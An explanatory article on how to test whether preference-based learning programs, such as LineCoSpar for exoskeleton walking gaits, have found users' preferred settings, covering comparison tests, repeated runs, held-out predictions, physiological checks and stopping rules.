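*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, the study with six able-bodied users, tested its results with fresh comparisons. Its program, LineCoSpar, adjusts six settings: step length, duration, width and height, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. With ten values for each setting there would be a million gaits, too many for the earlier step-length program to handle. LineCoSpar therefore works on a small part of the range at a time:

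1. It draws a line in a random direction through the gait it currently rates highest.
2. It updates its estimates for evenly spaced gaits along that line, and for every gait the user has already tried or suggested.
3. It picks one of these gaits by Thompson sampling, and the user walks with it.
4. As in the step-length study, the user compares this walk with the previous one and can suggest a change, here to any one of the six settings.

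The researchers first tested LineCoSpar on a standard mathematical function with six inputs. Simulated users followed the Bradley–Terry model, with each difference in value divided by a noise level c. The researchers report that the program tolerated noise up to about c = 0.5. At that level, users chose the worse option 12% of the time when two options differed by 1 and 40% of the time when they differed by 0.2. These errors were random, of the kind the program's answer model describes.

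In other simulations with randomly generated comfort functions, LineCoSpar tried high-valued gaits within about 20 trials. But the formula printed in the paper for these functions simplifies to a weighted sum of the six settings, so the best gait always has every setting at one end of its range. The simulated suggestions were also always improvements. LineCoSpar may need more trials with a person who prefers mid-range settings or sometimes suggests a change for the worse.

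The six human users had never worn an exoskeleton. Each completed 30 trials in about an hour. The researchers then had them do six more walks without saying that this was a test, to keep them from favoring a gait just because the program had chosen it. These walks gave four comparisons between the program's choice and randomly generated gaits. Four users preferred the program's choice all four times, one did so three times, and one only once.

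### What four comparisons can show

If the program had learned nothing and each answer were a coin toss, a user would prefer its choice in all four comparisons with probability 1/16, and at least one of six users would do so with probability 32%. The evidence about any one user is therefore weak. But the six users together preferred the program's choice in 20 of 24 comparisons, which would happen by luck in about one in 1,300 studies, so the program had clearly learned something about the group's preferences.

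A longer test for each user would be more informative. The table shows how likely an option is to pass two tests, depending on how often it really wins:

| Real chance of winning a comparison | Wins 4 of 4 | Wins 15 or more of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 2% |
| 60% | 13% | 13% |
| 70% | 24% | 42% |
| 80% | 41% | 80% |
| 90% | 66% | 99% |

The longer test is less likely to pass a useless choice and far more likely to pass a good one. But twenty comparisons would take an exoskeleton user most of another session. The designer also has to choose the number of comparisons in advance, because repeating the four-comparison test until the program passes gives a useless choice a 28% chance of passing within five attempts.

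### The user who preferred the program's choice only once

The paper doesn't explain the result for the last user, number 4 in its table. It could be bad luck. If the program's choice really wins 80% of the time for every user, the chance that at least one of six users prefers it no more than once in four comparisons is 15%. But dealing the observed 20 wins and four losses out to the six users at random gives one user at least three of the losses only about 5% of the time. So something may have been different about user 4, although this second calculation picks out the most unusual user after the fact.

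There are several possible differences:

- User 4 may have found most gaits about equally comfortable. With coin-toss answers, one win or none in four comparisons has a probability of 31%.
- Wrong answers may have misled the program. By its settings, it assumed that users err about 17% of the time when comparing two very different gaits. If user 4 erred more often, the program would have trusted the answers too much.
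- User 4's suggestions may have been poor. Each user could make up to 30 suggestions, alongside at most 29 comparisons, and the program counted each one as a preference for a gait the user might never have tried.
- User 4's preferences may have changed during a first hour in an exoskeleton, so that early answers no longer applied.

The researchers also fitted a formula for comfort to the other five users' choices, and it correctly predicted 75% of user 4's choices. This suggests user 4 was not answering at random, but with so few choices, random answers could easily have matched the predictions as often.

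Four answers can't show which explanation is right, and even 20 more of the same kind would only show how often the program's choice loses. Repeating some early comparisons would show whether user 4's preferences had changed or were too weak to give stable answers. If the answers were stable and a second run found a gait that user 4 clearly preferred, the search was probably at fault.

### Random rivals and strong ones

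A gait that wins every comparison with random gaits may still not be the best. Suppose a user errs on 10% of all pairs. The best gait then beats a random one 90% of the time, and a gait better than seven eighths of the others does so 80% of the time. With a million possible gaits, 125,000 would be better than that second gait. Telling the two apart reliably would take roughly 80 comparisons with random gaits.

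A newer study used many more comparisons, but it also compared the program's choice with random settings. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had five users choose between settings of a hip exoskeleton. Each setting consisted of six numbers describing how the motor's torque changes over a stride. Users made 20 comparisons per session, with two sessions at each of three walking speeds, and then compared the program's choice with random settings without being told that the test had begun. They preferred the program's choice 90.7% of the time. The paper's text mentions two test comparisons per session, while a diagram shows five. The reported percentages fit five, which would make the overall result 136 wins out of 150.

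That is strong evidence that the program does much better than chance. However, its choice won less often when the random setting produced a similar torque curve. Users find similar settings harder to tell apart, so this would happen whether the choice was the best setting or just a good one.

Strong rivals make the test more demanding. They could include the learner's second choice, the device's default, a setting the user has tuned by hand, or the chosen setting with one number changed. That change has to be large enough for the user to feel. In *Preference-based assistance optimization for lifting and lowering with a soft back exosuit*, Arens, Quirk and colleagues (2025) collected data on just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes in assistance that people can detect, which could guide how large to make the change.

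The ankle exoskeleton in the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* does some of this testing during the search. It presents new settings alongside the user's previous choice, so a setting stays in the comparison only if the user keeps choosing it. A neural network trained on earlier users' preferences ranks the new settings. This should produce better alternatives than random selection, but a user may never see the kind of setting they like if the network ranks it too low.

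If a strong rival wins most of its comparisons with the chosen option, the learner has missed a better one. An even split is harder to interpret, because a short test can't prove that the chosen option is better than a close rival. Showing reliably that one option beats another 60% of the time takes about 150 comparisons. For a user who only wants a comfortable gait, it may be enough that no rival is clearly better.

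### A second run from another start

Running the learner again from a different starting option, without using the first run's answers, can show that the first run got stuck because of early mistakes or an unlucky starting point. If the two runs end at different options, the user can compare those options several times. An even split suggests that both are about equally good, while a clear preference for one shows that at least one run failed to find the best option.

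Agreement between runs is weaker evidence. Suppose each run finds the right option 70% of the time and otherwise ends at the same wrong one. Two runs then disagree 42% of the time, and when they agree they are right 84% of the time. In the earlier example, the program assumed comfort only rises or falls with step length, and each run was equally likely to end at 8 or 18 centimetres. Two runs would disagree half the time, which would expose the problem. When they agreed, they would be as likely to be wrong as right. If the user makes the same systematic errors in both runs, they can also end at the same wrong option every time.

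Liu and colleagues started their program from scratch in each session, which would have allowed this check, but the settings they report are averages across sessions. Averaging can also produce a setting that no run recommended.

Some evidence suggests that people can find the same setting repeatedly. *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier ankle exoskeleton study in which users adjusted the timing and strength of the assistance themselves and reliably identified their preferred setting without seeing the numbers.

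### Predicting answers the learner has not seen

A learner can also set some answers aside, fit its model to the rest and predict the ones it set aside. If it gives one answer a 90% probability on each of 20 comparisons, it should be right about 18 times. With accurate probabilities, it would be right 14 times or fewer only about 1% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the answer model is overconfident or that the learner's hypotheses don't fit the user. The test works best on randomly chosen pairs, since the questions an active learner chooses are not typical of all comparisons.

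The usual score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the learner gave to the answer it then observed. Lower is better, and confident mistakes count heavily. In the example of raters who prefer the worse option B 60% of the time, a learner that is certain B is better and assumes a 20% error rate scores 0.78. Predicting 50% every time would score 0.69, which shows that the learner's model is wrong. But if the learner corrects its prediction from 80% to 60%, its score improves to 0.67 and it still chooses B. Held-out answers from the same raters contain the same bias, so predicting them well can't show that the raters are right.

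Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, used this score to test whether a program should share a user's answers between similar conditions, such as nearby walking speeds. Six people tried 101 ankle settings at each of three speeds. Six people, including three from the ankle study, did 26 trials of elbow settings in each of five combinations of load and prior exercise. Users could prefer either of two settings or call them tied, so a program that gave each answer a probability of one third would score 1.10.

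After five trials per condition, the program that shared answers scored 0.81 for the ankle and 1.01 for the elbow (lower is better). It did better for every user than a program that learned each condition separately. But 1.01 is only slightly better than 1.10, so the elbow predictions were still poor. Both programs may also do worse in normal use, where answers would be less consistent. When a user preferred a setting that they had rated lower, the researchers asked again until the conflict was resolved, and they kept only the final answers.

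Baek and colleagues also compared each program's estimates with a reference estimate based on all of a user's answers in that condition. With 20 elbow trials per condition, the program that shared answers predicted unseen answers better but matched the reference slightly less well. The reference itself may explain the weaker match. Those 20 trials made up 77% of the data behind it, and it came from the same kind of model as the separate program's estimates. Baek and colleagues caution that matching the reference better doesn't necessarily mean estimating the user's preferences better.

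A learner can also choose well without predicting everything well. In one set of their simulations, sharing answers didn't improve the learner's estimate across the whole range of settings, but the setting it recommended was better by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a learner only has to choose the best option, its prediction tests should therefore include enough pairs of options near the top.

### A judgment that does not share the bias

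The remaining check is for errors that raters would repeat in every comparison, run and held-out answer. It requires a source of judgment that is unlikely to share them. For example, if raters favor long chatbot replies, experts could check the facts in each reply.

Physiological measurements may not show which option an exoskeleton user prefers. Tucker and colleagues recorded how much energy users spent in their step-length study and found that it was no guide to users' preferences, because the exoskeleton does the walking and users don't have to make an effort.

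In a study by Schäfer and colleagues, 11 people adjusted four timings of a hip exoskeleton's assistance until they were satisfied. They used 16.6% less energy with their preferred settings than with the motors switched off. This confirms that the assistance helped, but not that they had found the best timings. Energy use did not change significantly when the researchers shifted each timing by up to 8% of a stride, so the measurement couldn't distinguish the chosen timings from many others nearby.

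Liu and colleagues compared the program's choice more directly with random settings. In two users, peak muscle activity was about 19% and 23% higher with random settings at two walking speeds. Muscle activity doesn't depend on the users' opinions, so this result supports the program's choice, though two people is a very small sample.

When a measurement conflicts with a user's preference, someone has to decide which to use as the standard. *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization* (Choe and colleagues, 2026) studied this conflict in nine stroke survivors using a device that stimulates the muscles that push the foot down. If the aim is comfort, higher energy use doesn't make the user's answer wrong, but if the aim is rehabilitation, a comfortable setting that does little for the person's walking may be the wrong choice.

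### When to stop asking

A learner also needs a rule for when to stop and submit its choice to these checks. It can stop when the probability that its choice is best passes a threshold, or when the expected remaining regret is small enough:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a v_a - v_{\text{chosen}} \,\middle|\, \text{answers}\right]$$

The learner can stop asking for comparisons once its expected regret is small enough. Expected regret is how much better the best option would be than the chosen one, averaged over the posterior. Unlike a threshold on the probability that the chosen option is best, this rule doesn't use up answers on separating options that are almost equally good.

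Both rules depend on the assumed error rate. A fixed budget, such as LineCoSpar's 30 trials, doesn't end early because of false confidence, but someone has to choose the number, usually with some error rate in mind. For example, suppose one of two options is better by 1, the learner assumes a 10% error rate, and the rater really errs 30% of the time:

| Rule | When the learner stops | Expected chance of a wrong choice | Real chance |
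|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least 95% | One option leads by two answers | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| Expected remaining regret of at most 0.1 | After one answer | 10% | 30% |
| Fixed budget of five answers | After five answers | 0.9% | 16.3% |

At the real error rate, the designer would need a fixed budget of 33 answers to get the reliability they expected. A designer can guard against this by planning for an error rate at the high end of the range estimated from a retest, and by reserving part of the budget for fresh comparisons.

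Some studies stop when the choice changes little between rounds or the user is satisfied. Liu and colleagues take the small changes in the last few rounds as a sign that their program had converged. But the program draws 90% of its candidates from near the settings it already rates highly, so its later choices would tend to be similar even if early errors had led it to the wrong region.

Schäfer and colleagues let users decide when to stop. Users took about 11 minutes on average and tried between 16 and 111 settings. This rule doesn't require assuming an error rate, but a user can be satisfied without having tried anything better. All the users started from the same timings and nearly always changed one timing at a time. On average, each explored only about half the range the group covered. Schäfer and colleagues suggest guiding users through the options more systematically. A second session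 from different starting timings would show whether users' choices depended on where they began.
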